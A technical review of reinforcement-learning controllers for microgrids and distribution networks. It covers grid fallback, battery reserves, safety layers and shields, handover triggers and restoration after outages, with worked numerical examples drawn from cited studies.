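Guo, Eckhert and colleagues (2025), in *AutoGrid AI*, trained controllers for three simulated microgrids connected to the main grid. The clearest test of the fallback to the grid uses data from Rye, a microgrid in Norway that supplies a farm and three households. Rye has a 225 kW wind turbine, 86.4 kW (peak) of solar panels and a 500 kWh battery, and its designers wanted it to run without the main grid as much as possible.

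The system has a forecaster and a controller. For Rye, the forecaster uses transformers (the type of neural network behind language models, not the electrical device) to predict renewable output from earlier hourly readings. The controller receives these forecasts and the current solar and wind output, load, price and hour. Every hour it picks one of seven permitted combinations of what to do with renewable energy, the battery and the grid, so it cannot order the battery to charge and discharge at once.

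Guo and colleagues trained it with proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, whose central objective is

L = E[ min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε) · A ) ]

Here A measures how much better an action turned out than expected, and ρ is the probability of that action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Clipping removes any gain from moving ρ more than ε away from 1, so a single update cannot change the policy much. This steadies training but does not limit the controller's commands.

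The reward for Rye included terms for buying and selling energy, a bonus for using renewable energy and a heavy penalty for unmet load. The team adjusted the weights by hand and reported that the chosen weights favoured islanded operation. The rewards for the other two sites explicitly encouraged independence from the grid. At Mesa del Sol in New Mexico, the reward deducted points for staying connected and for importing. For Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, the penalties for connection and for unmet load outweighed all the other terms.

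The Rye test covered about five weeks in February and March 2021 and compared the learned controller with two ordinary programs. The rule-based program uses the battery first and buys any remaining shortfall from the grid. The linear program minimises cost one week at a time with full knowledge of the week ahead, so nobody could use it on a real site.

| Program | Time islanded | Demand met from the grid |
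|---|---|---|
| Learned controller | 71.43% | 30.61% |
| Rule-based program | 72.1% | 17.9% |
| Linear program | 35.1% | 32% |

The learned controller was islanded about twice as often as the linear program, but that comparison means little because the linear program was set up to minimise cost, not grid use. The rule-based program is a fairer comparison, and it did better than the learned controller on this test. It spent slightly more time islanded, bought far less energy and cost less to run. Guo and colleagues attribute the learned controller's higher cost to its tendency to buy from the grid when it could have used the battery.

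The table supports this. The learned controller was connected to the grid for 28.57 per cent of the time and bought 30.61 per cent of total demand during that time, so on average it bought about 1.07 times the microgrid's average hourly demand in each connected hour. In effect, the grid carried the whole load whenever the switch was closed. The same calculation for the rule-based program gives about 0.64. Under a tight import limit, relying on the grid this heavily would mean shedding more load. The 900 kW site would have to shed 300 kW instead of 50 if its controller left the battery idle.

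The learned controller looked better on the Lac-Mégantic data, most of which the team had to synthesise. Running the microgrid for a month cost 23,156 Canadian dollars with the learned controller, 24,024 with the rules and 23,829 with the linear program. The learned controller was islanded 10.34 per cent of the time, while the others stayed below 1 per cent. However, the linear program knew the future, so it should normally have cost less than the learned controller. It was limited to 40 minutes of computing per week and could choose only one of buying, selling, charging and discharging in each step, so it may have been a weak baseline.

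### What a simulated grid cannot show

The Rye controller met 100 per cent of demand, but this is weak evidence of safety because the simulated grid always delivers, so a controller needs to do little more than buy whatever is missing. The rule-based program does this by design and also meets all demand. The linear program's equations, given in the appendix to *AutoGrid AI*, set no upper limit on the energy it may buy.

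The paper describes no test in which the grid was down, the microgrid could not connect to it, or it supplied less power than the controller requested. In the Rye simulation, the microgrid connects instantly, and the controller does not have to match frequency or phase. The tests mostly measure cost and independence from the grid, although the abstract claims an improvement in "operational resilience".

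Hourly data can also hide short peaks in imports. An import that averages 250 kW over an hour could be 400 kW for 20 minutes and 175 kW for the other 40, and a breaker set just above 300 kW would trip during the peak. The load in the Rye test period was significantly higher on average than in the training data, so Guo and colleagues scaled it down to make the comparison fair. That is defensible for comparing programs, but it removes the kind of unusually heavy demand that makes a site run short of power.

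Other simulators also assume the grid can supply unlimited power. In Salaorni and colleagues' work, the controller chooses what fraction of a shortfall the battery covers, and the grid supplies the rest. *Gym4ReaL*, a set of test environments for reinforcement learning by Salaorni, De Paola and colleagues (2025), includes a microgrid that works the same way. Their learned controller earned more than the fixed rules over 28 test episodes, but its results varied widely between episodes.

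### How a reward for independence can delay a connection

Suppose a reward deducts c points for each step that the site is connected and U points for each step with unmet load. If p is the chance of running short in the next step while islanded, then staying islanded for one more step pays as long as

p · U < c

With c = 1 and U = 50, the controller stays islanded until the chance of a shortfall exceeds 2 per cent. This rule may be acceptable for car charging, but it is a poor one for medical equipment.

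If the simulator connects the microgrid to the national grid instantly, a controller that sees the current load and generation loses nothing by waiting until the hour that supply falls short. Training will therefore favour a policy that connects at the last possible moment. On a real site, where the checks and the matching may take ten minutes, that policy connects too late.

Nothing in the Rye results indicates that the controller did this, and if anything it turned to the grid too readily. At Mesa del Sol, a reward for independence led the controller to run the microgrid's generator and fuel cell at high power throughout the day. Guo and colleagues think it did so to ensure that the microgrid could stay disconnected and still meet all of its load, and they suggest a penalty for wasted power. Rewarding independence may therefore waste fuel at a site that has it, but is more likely to delay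 connection to the grid at a site with only a battery.

Raising U doesn't solve this, because the right value is as hard to estimate as the blackout penalty for the three parallel lines. A fixed rule outside the learned controller is safer. It can divide the battery energy above the reserve by the discharge rate, and request a connection when the result falls below the time needed to connect plus a margin. If 100 kWh remain above the reserve and the battery is discharging at 200 kW, the island has 30 minutes. With ten minutes to connect and a margin of fifteen, the request has to go out within the next five minutes, even if staying islanded would earn a higher reward. The controller would need most of this calculation anyway to pass EPRI's tests, which require a running estimate of how long the island can support its critical loads. Training with random delays and refused connections would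 also help, by giving the learned controller an incentive to request a connection early.

### How the fallback fails at a single site

The most basic failure is detecting a shortfall too late. A controller that takes readings every five minutes or every hour can miss a shortfall that will black out an islanded microgrid in less than a second. The time-remaining rule catches slow shortfalls, but sudden ones need relays that measure frequency and voltage continuously and shed a preset block of load without waiting for a command from the controller.

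A battery can also run out during the transfer. If it is the grid-forming unit, it has to keep the island running until the checks and matching are finished, and if it empties before then, the island loses power. The site can then connect its dead network to the grid without matching, but its customers have already had an outage. A reserve that the learned controller cannot use guards against this. Supplying 250 kW for ten minutes takes about 42 kWh, and a site that must also keep running when the national grid fails needs a much larger reserve.

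Exceeding the import limit can turn a small shortage into a large one. If the 900 kW site draws 350 kW from the grid and the breaker opens, the site loses all 350 kW at once and must shed that much load within moments or collapse. The danger is greatest just after an outage, when refrigerators and heaters that have been off all start together and draw more than usual. A fixed program at the connection should therefore measure the import directly, shed interruptible loads before the import reaches the breaker's limit, and restore loads in stages.

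When supply hovers around the point where the site connects, the switch may open and close repeatedly. A controller like the one for Mesa del Sol, which makes an islanding decision every five minutes, could in principle switch 288 times a day. Each change wears the switch and risks a failed transfer, and after a grid disturbance the site may also have to wait out the five-minute delay. The usual safeguard is to leave a gap between the thresholds for connecting and islanding. For example, the site might connect when 25 minutes of battery remain but island again only when the battery is 70 per cent full and the forecast shows two hours of surplus. Requiring a minimum time in each state limits switching further. EPRI tests whether the controller respects similar minimum running and resting times for generators and batteries.

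The hardest failure to guard against is a national grid that is itself short of power. Local and national shortages tend to coincide, because a cold, still evening empties batteries at neighbouring sites too and raises demand across the country. If many sites connect at once, their combined demand can deepen the grid's shortage. The grid's frequency may also be outside the permitted range, in which case the site has to stay islanded. A site should therefore plan for the grid operator to lower its import limit at any time, possibly to zero, and should rehearse its shedding plan with a limit of zero. With that limit and 300 kW of solar, the 900 kW site has to shed 350 kW while its battery is at full discharge and 600 kW once the battery reaches its reserve. The 600 kW is 100 kW more than the interruptible and priority groups together, and the site has to shed even more after sunset.

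## Keeping a microgrid supplied when the national grid fails

A battery earns money by charging when electricity is cheap and discharging when it is expensive, so a controller that minimises the electricity bill tends to leave it nearly empty after the evening peak. If the national grid fails at that point, the site has only its local generation to run on. Training does little to prevent this because most training data contain no outages, so the controller is rarely penalised for keeping too little charge to get through one.

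The usual remedy is a reserve that the controller may not sell. Take a site with critical loads of 200 kW that have to keep running through a four-hour outage, and 50 kW of local generation that it can count on. The battery has to supply the difference:

reserve = (critical load − assured generation) × outage length = (200 − 50) × 4 = 600 kWh

If 5 per cent of the energy is lost on the way out of the battery, this figure rises to about 632 kWh. The examples below ignore losses.

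Suppose the battery holds 1,000 kWh at the start of the evening peak, when electricity sells for €0.40 per kWh, and recharging overnight costs €0.10 per kWh. Without a reserve, the controller sells everything and makes €300. With a 600 kWh reserve, it can sell only 400 kWh and makes €120, so the reserve costs the owner €180 a night. Planning to recharge at midnight doesn't make it safe to sell the reserve, because the grid may fail before then.

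The reserve also has to change with the forecast. If an outage begins before dawn, local generation might be 50 kW for the first two hours and 350 kW for the next two. Over the four hours it equals the critical load exactly, yet a site with an empty battery would go dark at once. Working backwards from the end of the outage, in steps of one hour, gives the right answer:

E(t) = max(0, E(t+1) + load − generation)

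Here E(t) is the energy the battery needs at hour t. It needs 300 kWh at the start, 150 kWh at hour one and none from hour two onward.

### Safe battery states and corrected actions

Eichelbeck, Markgraf and Althoff (2022), in *Contingency-constrained economic dispatch with safe reinforcement learning*, built this kind of backward calculation into a safety layer. The contingency in the title is the loss of every connection to outside grids for a set time, which they said earlier research had neglected. Their islanding constraint requires the batteries' charge to stay within a safe set at every step. The safe set contains each state of charge from which the microgrid could run alone for the set time without pushing any battery past its limits. The safety layer computes it as follows:

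1. Start at the end of the imagined outage, when any charge within the batteries' limits is acceptable.
2. Go back one step and find every charge from which some permitted battery power leads into that set. The batteries have to match local load minus local generation exactly, because the grid supplies nothing.
3. Discard any charge outside the batteries' limits.
4. Repeat until the start of the outage.

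For one battery, the result is a range of charge levels. With two, it becomes an area, since one battery can be low if the other holds enough energy and can deliver it fast enough. Eichelbeck and colleagues describe these areas as constrained zonotopes, a family of many-sided shapes that keeps the computation manageable as batteries are added. The set also has an upper limit, because their model does not allow solar output to be reduced and a full battery could not absorb a midday surplus.

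The learned controller proposes a power a for each battery and for the grid connection. The safety layer then finds the closest action u that passes every check:

minimise ‖a − u‖², subject to power balance, the power limits, and a next battery state inside the safe set

The layer changes a proposal only if it is unsafe. Suppose the site with the 600 kWh reserve has 610 kWh stored and needs 250 kW beyond its local generation. The controller proposes to discharge at 400 kW for 15 minutes, which would use 100 kWh, and export the spare 150 kW. Only 10 kWh of the stored energy is above the reserve, so the layer cuts the discharge to 40 kW and replaces the export with a 210 kW import.

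With an import limit of 150 kW, no action would pass, as at the 900 kW site. Eichelbeck and colleagues avoid such cases by assuming the equipment is large enough for the chosen outage length.

### The three-way comparison

They tested the method on a simulated house with a solar panel, a 5 kW grid connection and two batteries, each with about 6.2 kWh of usable storage. The load and solar data came from real measurements. The controller acted once a minute, and the safe set covered a one-hour outage. The reward penalized the cost of electricity and battery wear, as well as the size of each correction.

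The comparison used two trained agents in three arrangements. The first agent trained with the full safety layer, then ran both with that layer and without the islanding safeguard. The baseline agent never had that safeguard, but it was penalized in training whenever its batteries left the safe set. A simpler safety layer still enforced power balance, power limits and battery limits on the baseline.

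| Result over 50 simulated days | Full safety layer | Same agent, no islanding safeguard | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest shortfall below the safe set (kWh) | 0.000000061 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Mean cost per day | 122.69 | 121.39 | 114.34 |
| Mean penalty per day | 120.96 | 128.16 | 156.10 |

A house that draws 1 kW from its batteries would lose power 40 minutes before the hour is up if they were 0.67 kWh short. The baseline did not learn to keep its reserve from the penalty alone. Training with the full layer helped somewhat, but the agent still fell 0.40 kWh short once the layer was turned off, so the layer has to stay on after training.

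The shortfall in the first column is about 0.2 joules, enough to run a 10-watt bulb for a fiftieth of a second. It comes from the numerical solver, which treats a constraint as met if the violation is no more than about 10⁻⁸. A designer who wants no violations can add a slightly larger margin to the safe set.

The costs have no stated unit and are too large to be euros per day for one house, but they can still be compared. The full layer cost 7 per cent more than the baseline. Most of that increase came from the agent's more cautious policy, because it remained when the safeguard was off.

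During training, the agent with the full layer reached a higher average reward than the baseline. Eichelbeck and colleagues don't report each controller's reward in the evaluation, but combining cost and penalty with the equal weights used in training gives roughly −122, −125 and −135. They conclude that the full layer improves performance as well as safety. It did improve the reward, which includes the penalties, but the baseline was cheaper to run.

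Computing time was not an obstacle. The slowest correction took 0.23 seconds on a laptop processor, with a minute available for each.

### What the guarantee depends on

The guarantee covers only outages up to the chosen length. A one-hour reserve would not have covered the Iberian blackout. Restoration took 12 hours in Portugal, and supplying a net draw of 150 kW for that long would require 1,800 kWh. A site can make a smaller reserve last longer by shedding load early. In the four-hour example, 300 kWh remains after two hours, and cutting the critical load from 200 to 125 kW at that point would make it last four more hours.

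The forecast error also has to stay within a known bound. The safety layer plans for the low end of predicted generation minus load, but weather and customer demand can push the error past any bound a designer picks. If generation is 30 kW instead of 50 and the load is 220 kW instead of 200, the 600 kWh lasts about 3 hours and 10 minutes instead of 4 hours. The test was easy in this respect, because Eichelbeck and colleagues made their forecasts by adding a little random noise to smoothed measurements of the actual outcomes.

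As a battery ages, its reserve can shrink without any change in the charge reading, because many systems report charge as a percentage. On a new 1,000 kWh battery, 60 per cent is 600 kWh. If ageing has reduced the capacity to 800 kWh, 60 per cent is only 480 kWh, which lasts 3 hours and 12 minutes at a load of 150 kW. The 2022 model includes wear as a cost but keeps capacity fixed, so a real installation would need regular capacity tests and a reserve set in kilowatt-hours.

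The model also tracks only energy and active power, so it does not represent whether the battery inverters can hold voltage and frequency at the moment the grid fails. A site with a full reserve could still lose power if its protection trips during the disconnection.

### Sharing reserves in Adjuntas

A microgrid can get through a longer outage by drawing power from a neighbouring microgrid. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory have studied this in Adjuntas, a mountain town in Puerto Rico. Hurricane Maria cut off power across the island in 2017, and some communities waited almost a year for it to return. The town square now has two solar microgrids serving 14 businesses. According to *Sharing Power*, a 2023 trade press article from Microgrid Knowledge, they are designed to run for up to 10 days in an outage.

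Ferrari, Olama and colleagues, in *Networked Microgrids for Improved Resilient Operation*, give the batteries' capacities as 663 and 442 kWh. Without recharging, the batteries could supply an average of less than 5 kW to all 14 businesses combined over ten days, so meeting the ten-day target depends on solar power recharging them each day. Damage to the solar panels is therefore the most serious threat to such a site.

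Ferrari and colleagues simulated this by disconnecting a 40 kW solar inverter, which removed close to half of the western microgrid's generation. On its own, the western microgrid had to shed load to keep its battery above 20 per cent. When the two microgrids were linked, the battery stayed above that level without shedding load.

Each microgrid's own controller reports only its forecast surplus or shortage to a coordinating program. This program, whose behaviour was not learned, raises or lowers a price until offers and requests match. Each local controller then schedules its own equipment. The microgrids were simulated in real time, while the coordinator ran on a separate computer and exchanged commands with the simulator.

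*Optimal Network Reconfiguration and Scheduling With Hardware-in-the-Loop Validation for Improved Microgrid Resilience* (Chen, Olama and colleagues, 2025) modelled a three-microgrid version of the same site. A conventional optimisation program chose the switch positions and battery schedules. When the largest solar array lost half its output, the microgrids had to shed load if they were separate but not if they were linked. The paper gives the amount shed as 608.78 kW in one place and 608.78 kVA in another, so the energy involved is unclear. In hardware-in-the-loop tests, which connected a real switch controller to a simulated network, the batteries' charge closely followed the program's predictions.

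Chen and colleagues also tested a rule that kept the charge levels of the three batteries within five percentage points of each other. Without it, the cheapest schedule may drain one battery while the others stay full, leaving that microgrid with little stored energy if the link then fails. The rule makes the microgrids exchange power more often, but keeps their batteries about equally full in case of an unexpected separation.

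The project's final report, *Resilient Operation of Networked Community Microgrids with High Solar Penetration*, describes a smaller field test in which the team linked two kilowatt-scale microgrids belonging to Casa Pueblo, a community organisation in Adjuntas. The link used direct current, so the two sides did not have to match frequency and phase. It moved controlled amounts of power between the microgrids and balanced their batteries.

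### Restarting after the reserve runs out

If the reserve runs out, the microgrid needs a black start. According to *Model Predictive Black Start for Dynamic Formation of DER-Led Microgrids* (2025), local networks increasingly rely on batteries with grid-forming inverters for this, because diesel and other thermal generation may arrive late or not at all. A battery drained to its lower limit cannot provide a black start, so a site should stop supplying customers while it still has enough energy to power its controls and re-energise the network.

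Reconnecting each block of load can disturb the frequency of a small islanded microgrid. *Synchronization-Safe Dynamic Microgrid Formation for DER-Led Distribution System Restoration* (2026) combines graph learning, which works on the network's layout, with a plan that restores as much load as possible, weighted by importance. The plan must keep frequency within security limits, including when microgrids synchronise with each other.

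*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Frequency and Voltage-Constrained Networked Microgrid Restoration* (Selim, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, with Oak Ridge participation) describes a learned controller for the stage just after a black start. The controller sets the active and reactive power of each inverter under voltage and frequency constraints, and it has to share the load properly among them. On a simulated 123-bus network, violations of the sharing requirement stayed within a 5 per cent budget, and voltage built up in 0.01 seconds on average, less than one cycle of a 60 Hz supply. Transformers can draw a large surge of current when voltage appears suddenly, so the result needs testing on hardware.

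Restoration may also have to work without communications, whose failure slowed the recovery in Spain and Portugal. *Autonomous Restoration of Networked Microgrids Using Communication-Free Smart Sensing and Protection Units* (2023) demonstrated a restart without communications on a hardware testbed with 24 grid-forming inverters.

### Learning which loads to restore

Once the network is live, the controller must set how much load to restore and how much energy to hold back. In *Toward Adaptive Grid Resilience*, ul Abdeen, Gill and Jin (2026) trained a controller for this on a simulated 13-bus network cut off from the main grid. The network had 15 critical loads, a battery, a microturbine with limited fuel, and solar and wind generation. The controller acted every five minutes for six hours. Its reward favoured high-priority loads and penalised dropping a load it had already restored.

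A policy trained for one outage may do poorly in another, and operators have little time to retrain during an emergency. ul Abdeen and colleagues therefore used meta-learning, which looks for a starting policy that adapts quickly. For each practice outage, the algorithm makes many randomly altered copies of the policy, runs them in the simulator and shifts the parameters towards the copies that scored well. After practice outage m, it updates the starting point φ using the parameters φ̂ that it found for that outage:

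φ(new) = φ + (φ̂ − φ) / m

With this step size, the starting point is the average of all the policies trained so far. The team generated 60 outages with different demands and used 32 for training. The policy needed two to four practice runs to adapt to a new outage, compared with 15 to 20 for ordinary reinforcement learning.

They compared it with three alternatives over 15 test scenarios: model predictive control, a conventional method that recalculates the best plan at every step from the latest forecast; warm-start learning, which reuses a policy from an earlier outage; and MAML, a standard meta-learning algorithm.

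| Method | Average time a load was without power | Load restored | Time to restore 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| New meta-learning method | 135.3 min | 96% | 305 min |
| Model predictive control | 184.7 min | 82% | Not reached |
| MAML | 203.5 min | 44% | Not reached |
| Warm-start learning | 230.0 min | 68% | Not reached |

In one scenario, model predictive control restored many loads early, while the wind was strong, and had to disconnect some of them when the wind dropped. The learned controller restored fewer loads at first and charged the battery instead.

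ul Abdeen and colleagues argue that conventional optimisation is too slow for emergencies, but this is doubtful for networks of this size. Chen and colleagues' program scheduled a full day on a 33-bus network in about two seconds. Forecast error is a better argument for learning. With perfect forecasts, model predictive control scored 19.98 and a learned controller with a two-hour forecast scored 18.95. With 25 per cent error, the scores were 12.86 and 16.64. However, these figures are for a simpler controller without meta-learning, and the team trained a separate one for each level of error. A real operator wouldn't know in advance how wrong the forecast will be.

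The learned controller also lacks a guarantee like the one in the 2022 dispatch study. It receives a very large penalty for voltage violations, but no layer blocks them. Vu, Vu and colleagues (2023) took a stricter approach in *Safe Exploration Reinforcement Learning for Load Restoration using Invalid Action Masking*, removing invalid actions before the agent could choose them. They reported no violations of physical constraints, again in simulation.

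ul Abdeen and colleagues begin their test after the black start has succeeded, with the network energised and all generators synchronised. The layout then stays fixed and each load's demand stays constant. Constant demand leaves out the surge that follows a real outage, so a block of load that fits the plan may overload the island when the switch closes.

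## A home battery and a distribution network that hand control to a simpler program

A learned controller can also hand full control to a fallback controller until conditions improve. This works only if the handover happens early enough, because no fallback controller can recover a system from every state.

Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, give the condition in exact form. Let D be the set of states from which the fallback controller can keep the system within its limits from then on. If the learned controller proposes action a in state s, the action may go ahead only if

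F(s, a) ⊆ D

Here F(s, a) contains every state the action might lead to, however unlikely. If any of them lies outside D, the fallback controller acts instead. A system that starts in D therefore stays there, because every approved action has passed this test and the fallback controller's actions end in D by definition. This guarantee doesn't hold outside D, so the monitor has to hand over control before the system leaves D.

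For example, an islanded site might have a diesel engine that needs 15 minutes to start. The fallback controller starts the engine and cuts the load to the critical 120 kW, so it needs 120 kW × 0.25 h = 30 kWh from the battery. The battery has 45 kWh available, and the learned controller proposes to serve every load for another five minutes. At the expected load of 168 kW, this uses 14 kWh and leaves 31 kWh, which is enough. But the load could reach 204 kW, which would use 17 kWh and leave only 28 kWh. The proposal therefore fails the test, and the fallback controller takes over while the battery still has 45 kWh.

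The islanding constraint on battery reserves applies the same rule to outages of a fixed length. Jin and colleagues assume that the fallback controller and its safe set are already available. For a large network, finding that set takes most of the effort. On transmission grids, designers often check each action in a grid simulator instead of finding the set.

### Correcting a command or replacing it

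When a command fails the check, the equipment still needs an instruction. Replacement sends the fallback controller's command. Projection, the usual method in safety layers, sends the permitted command closest to the original. Both often take less computation than removing unsafe actions before the learned controller chooses, because they require finding only one safe action rather than all of them.

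Projection keeps more of the learned controller's decision but requires solving an optimisation problem at every step. Su and colleagues warn that safety layers often treat each limit as a linear function of the command and may assume that only one limit matters at a time. Neither assumption is reliable when several voltages and line flows approach their limits together. *Enforcing Policy Feasibility Constraints through Differentiable Projection for Energy Optimization* (2021) builds the projection into the neural network as a differentiable layer, so training can account for the correction.

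Google's 2018 cooling controller is an early industrial example of an external check. The local control system verified the controller's settings, and that check would have stayed in place even if the learned program had a fault.

Replacing a controller's unsafe actions can keep a system safe but prevent it from doing its job. Jin and colleagues trained an agent to cross a small grid of cells, then put obstacles on its usual path. A shield that replaced every unsafe move with "stop" prevented a collision, but the agent stayed in front of the obstacle indefinitely. A battery at its reserve level could get stuck in the same way if the learned controller commanded a discharge at every step and the fallback was to hold the charge.

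A shield that also simulated the next step found a way round. Looking further ahead takes more computing. Even in this toy problem, the time per move rose from 1.15 seconds with one step of prediction to 1.76 seconds with two. The tests involved no power equipment.

### The 2024 home test

Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues (2024), in *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning, model predictive control*, tested a safety layer and a fallback on real hardware. They used four copies of a house's electrical system in Belgium, each with solar panels, a battery and an official grid meter. Nobody lived there, and electric heaters reproduced the recorded consumption of one household and the charging of one electric car.

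The test compared four programs. The simplest followed fixed rules that stored surplus solar power, discharged the battery to meet the load and charged the car at full power on arrival. The second was a decision tree that an algorithm had picked from about a million candidates in simulation. The third was model predictive control. The fourth was a reinforcement learning program that first imitated the fixed rules on three months of data and then kept learning in the houses.

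Each program set the power of the battery and the car charger every 15 minutes. The programs switched between houses daily so that none benefited from a better battery, and each ran for 48 usable days between April and June 2024. The team discarded another 19 days because of faults such as unresponsive batteries and tripped breakers.

A safety layer checked the commands of all four programs every five seconds. It was meant to keep each house's exchange with the grid within 9.2 kW, based on the rating of the main breaker in three of the houses. Suppose the appliances in a house draw 2 kW while a program requests 4 kW for the battery and 7 kW for the car. (This house is invented, as no battery in the test could charge at more than 3.2 kW.) The total is 13 kW, which is 3.8 kW too much. If x and y are the cuts to the battery and the car, the nearest permitted point minimises

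x² + y², subject to x + y = 3.8

and the answer is 1.9 kW each. The battery gets 2.1 kW and the car 5.1 kW.

The objective printed in the paper gives a different result, because it adds the two changes before squaring them:

½ · (x + y)²

With both commands in kilowatts, this equals 7.22 whether the 3.8 kW is taken from the car, the battery or any mix of the two, so the split depends on the solver. When the original request needed no correction, the formula also gives a perfect score to adding 1 kW to one device and taking 1 kW from the other. The formula may be a misprint. Every split meets the grid limit, which is a separate constraint, but the owner may care whether the car is charged by morning.

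Even the corrected formula's result depends on the units used to measure the cuts. If each cut were measured as a share of the device's maximum power (4 kW for the battery and 7.4 kW for the charger), the formula would cut about 0.9 kW from the battery and 2.9 kW from the car.

### The self-consumption fallback

If a request is too far from anything permitted, the layer discards it and switches the battery to self-consumption, which means storing surplus solar power and discharging to meet the load. It then recalculates how fast the car may charge, because charging at full power could still trip the breaker. This trigger is more about cost than safety. Projection would have brought the request within the limit, but Ruddick and colleagues reason that a request so far outside it was probably a poor decision.

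They set the trigger at a distance of 1,000,000 but give no unit. If the unit is watts, the threshold is a megawatt, which no house could reach. If the number is the value of the printed objective in watts squared, a total correction of about 1.4 kW would trigger the fallback, and so would the 3.8 kW in the example. Their results do not separate uses of the fallback from ordinary corrections, so it is hard to say how much the fallback contributed.

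Self-consumption also fails the condition for a safe handover unless the safety layer stays on. The fixed rules used self-consumption all the time, and they activated the layer more often than any other program. They drained the battery early, leaving nothing to offset the load when the car was charging. Recorded household consumption alone peaked at 9,229 watts over the year, slightly above the limit. With an empty battery and no sun, no command to the battery or the car could have kept such a peak within the limit. The layer would have had to keep some charge in the battery in advance.

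### Costs and violations

| Program | Electricity cost, 48 days | Energy drawn above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | €171.7 | 408.4 Wh |
| Decision tree | €171.7 | 27.1 Wh |
| Model predictive control | €172.8 | 295.5 Wh |
| Reinforcement learning | €216.1 | 593.9 Wh |

Reinforcement learning cost about a quarter more than the other methods. It had run for only 12 days in each house, while in an earlier simulation study it needed about two years to match model predictive control. Ruddick and colleagues project that learning for that long would add about €334 to each house's bills, which might still be less than the engineering cost of the alternatives. The projection assumes steady improvement, but performance in one of the four houses got slightly worse over the test.

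The decision tree also learned from data, and it had by far the fewest violations. Its commands were easy to read, and it charged the cars at lower power. So the poor result, which came from a program that was still exploring, doesn't count against learned controllers in general.

The violations were small. For the reinforcement learning program, they were equivalent to exceeding the limit by 1 kW for 36 minutes in 48 days. The experiment itself may have caused some of them, because every battery had to be full at the daily changeover and this forced charging sometimes coincided with charging the car. Even so, a layer with a correct model should have prevented nearly all of them.

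The main problem was how the batteries behaved when nearly empty. Two of them stopped discharging at 5 per cent. Another stopped below 10 per cent and would not start again until it had recharged past that level. None of this was in the manufacturers' documents, so the layer relied on battery power that was not available. Heater calibration errors and delays between sensors caused most of the other problems.

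The layer also counted only active power, but the heaters and their dimmers drew reactive power too. A breaker carries the current for both, and the main breaker of one house blew. Halfway through the test, the team changed the limit to 9.2 kVA of apparent power, which combines active and reactive power. This left room for about 8.7 kW of active power. By the same ratio, the original limit of 9.2 kW had allowed about 9.7 kVA, 6 per cent more than the breaker's rating.

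The layer's solver crashed in about one run in 3,000, for no clear reason, so a designer needs a default command that doesn't depend on the solver.

The decision tree for one house had a fault that a feasibility check would not correct, because every command was within the limits. The tree charged the battery from midnight until the afternoon, which may have suited its training data from January to March. In the sunnier test months, the house bought power that its solar panels could have supplied.

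### Handing over when predictions disagree

A different trigger hands over control when the learned controller's training may not apply. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) uses one in a simulated distribution network. The learned controller sets generators, batteries, transformer taps and capacitor banks (which supply reactive power). When its uncertainty is high, an optimisation program takes over.

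Some uncertainty comes from the world, such as passing clouds, and more data will not remove it. The rest comes from gaps in what the controller has learned. Zhang separates the two with several neural networks called critics, each of which predicts the whole range of possible future rewards for an action. The program also runs each critic several times with randomly chosen parts of the network switched off. In the first test network, five critics with four runs each gave 20 predictions. The uncertainty score measures how much these predictions differ:

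U = (1/B) · Σ W(P_b, P*)²

P_b is one of the B predicted distributions and P* is their average. W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another.

Suppose two critics both predict that the reward will be −10 or −30 with equal chance. Each prediction has a variance of 100, but U is zero because the predictions are the same. If one critic instead predicts exactly −10 and the other exactly −30, neither prediction includes any randomness, but U is 100 because each is 10 away from their average of −20. Only this disagreement between critics counts towards a handover.

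Zhang calibrates the threshold on states kept out of training. For each state, Zhang compares the learned controller's long-run results with those of a reference policy, and classes the state as critical if the learned controller earns much less reward or breaks the limits much more. The designer chooses an acceptable miss rate and sets the threshold so that only this share of the critical states scores below it. With 200 critical states and a miss rate of 5 per cent, the threshold lies near the tenth-lowest score, and about 190 states trigger the fallback. Critical states of a new kind may fail to trigger it more often.

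The main test network had 907 buses, and the controller's commands had 286 dimensions. With a miss rate of 10 per cent, the fallback took over in 75.8 per cent of the held-out episodes and removed 94 per cent of the critical gap in constraint costs between the learned controller and the reference. With a miss rate of 20 per cent, it took over in 61.5 per cent of episodes and removed 88 per cent of the gap.

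The fallback helped in these tests, but the learned controller was in control less than half the time. The tests focus on unusual conditions, so an ordinary week might need fewer handovers. Still, a learned controller's main advantage over an optimiser is speed. If the optimiser has to be ready at any step and takes over in most episodes, the operator needs a fast enough optimiser anyway.

The score was only slightly better than simpler statistical methods at telling unfamiliar episodes from familiar ones, but much better at picking out episodes in which the controller did badly. Its rank correlation with lost reward was 0.61, while the simpler methods had slightly negative correlations. Its correlation with constraint costs was 0.46, which is useful, but some harmful episodes could still get low scores.

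Zhang's rule doesn't check whether the optimiser can keep the network safe after a handover. The optimiser finds the cheapest permitted settings for one step, so it may use battery energy that the next hour needs. When the uncertainty score is high, the network may already be in a state from which the optimiser can't keep it safe. Even when the score is low, the learned controller's next action may put the network in such a state.

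### What each trigger misses

| Problem | Infeasibility trigger | Uncertainty trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong model of the equipment | Misses it, and may approve an unsafe command | Responds only if the readings look unfamiliar |
| False sensor reading | Checks the command against the false value | Often responds, but not always |
| Confident error by the learned controller | Responds only if the command breaks a modelled limit | Misses it |
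| Conditions unlike the calibration data | Responds only if the command breaks a modelled limit | May respond, but the chosen miss rate no longer applies |

The home batteries are an example of a wrong model. Uncertainty scores might not have helped, because a battery at 8 per cent charge looks the same whether or not it will deliver power. Zhang lists ageing cables and corroded conductors among the anomalies that can mislead a learned controller, but the test scenarios change only the sensor readings, loads, solar output and prices.

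False sensor readings are harder to handle. In Zhang's simulated attacks on the sensors, the uncertainty score generally rose as the attack grew stronger, most clearly when the attacker knew the learned model. When the attacker could only query the controller, the score rose at some hours of the day. However, these attacks aimed to make the critics predict worse results. None tried to keep the uncertainty score low, which an attacker who knew about the trigger would probably try to do.

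A handover also may not help when a sensor is faulty. If a voltage sensor reports 230 V when the true value is 255 V, a fallback optimiser that reads the same sensor will also choose the wrong settings. The fallback controller needs at least some measurements of its own.

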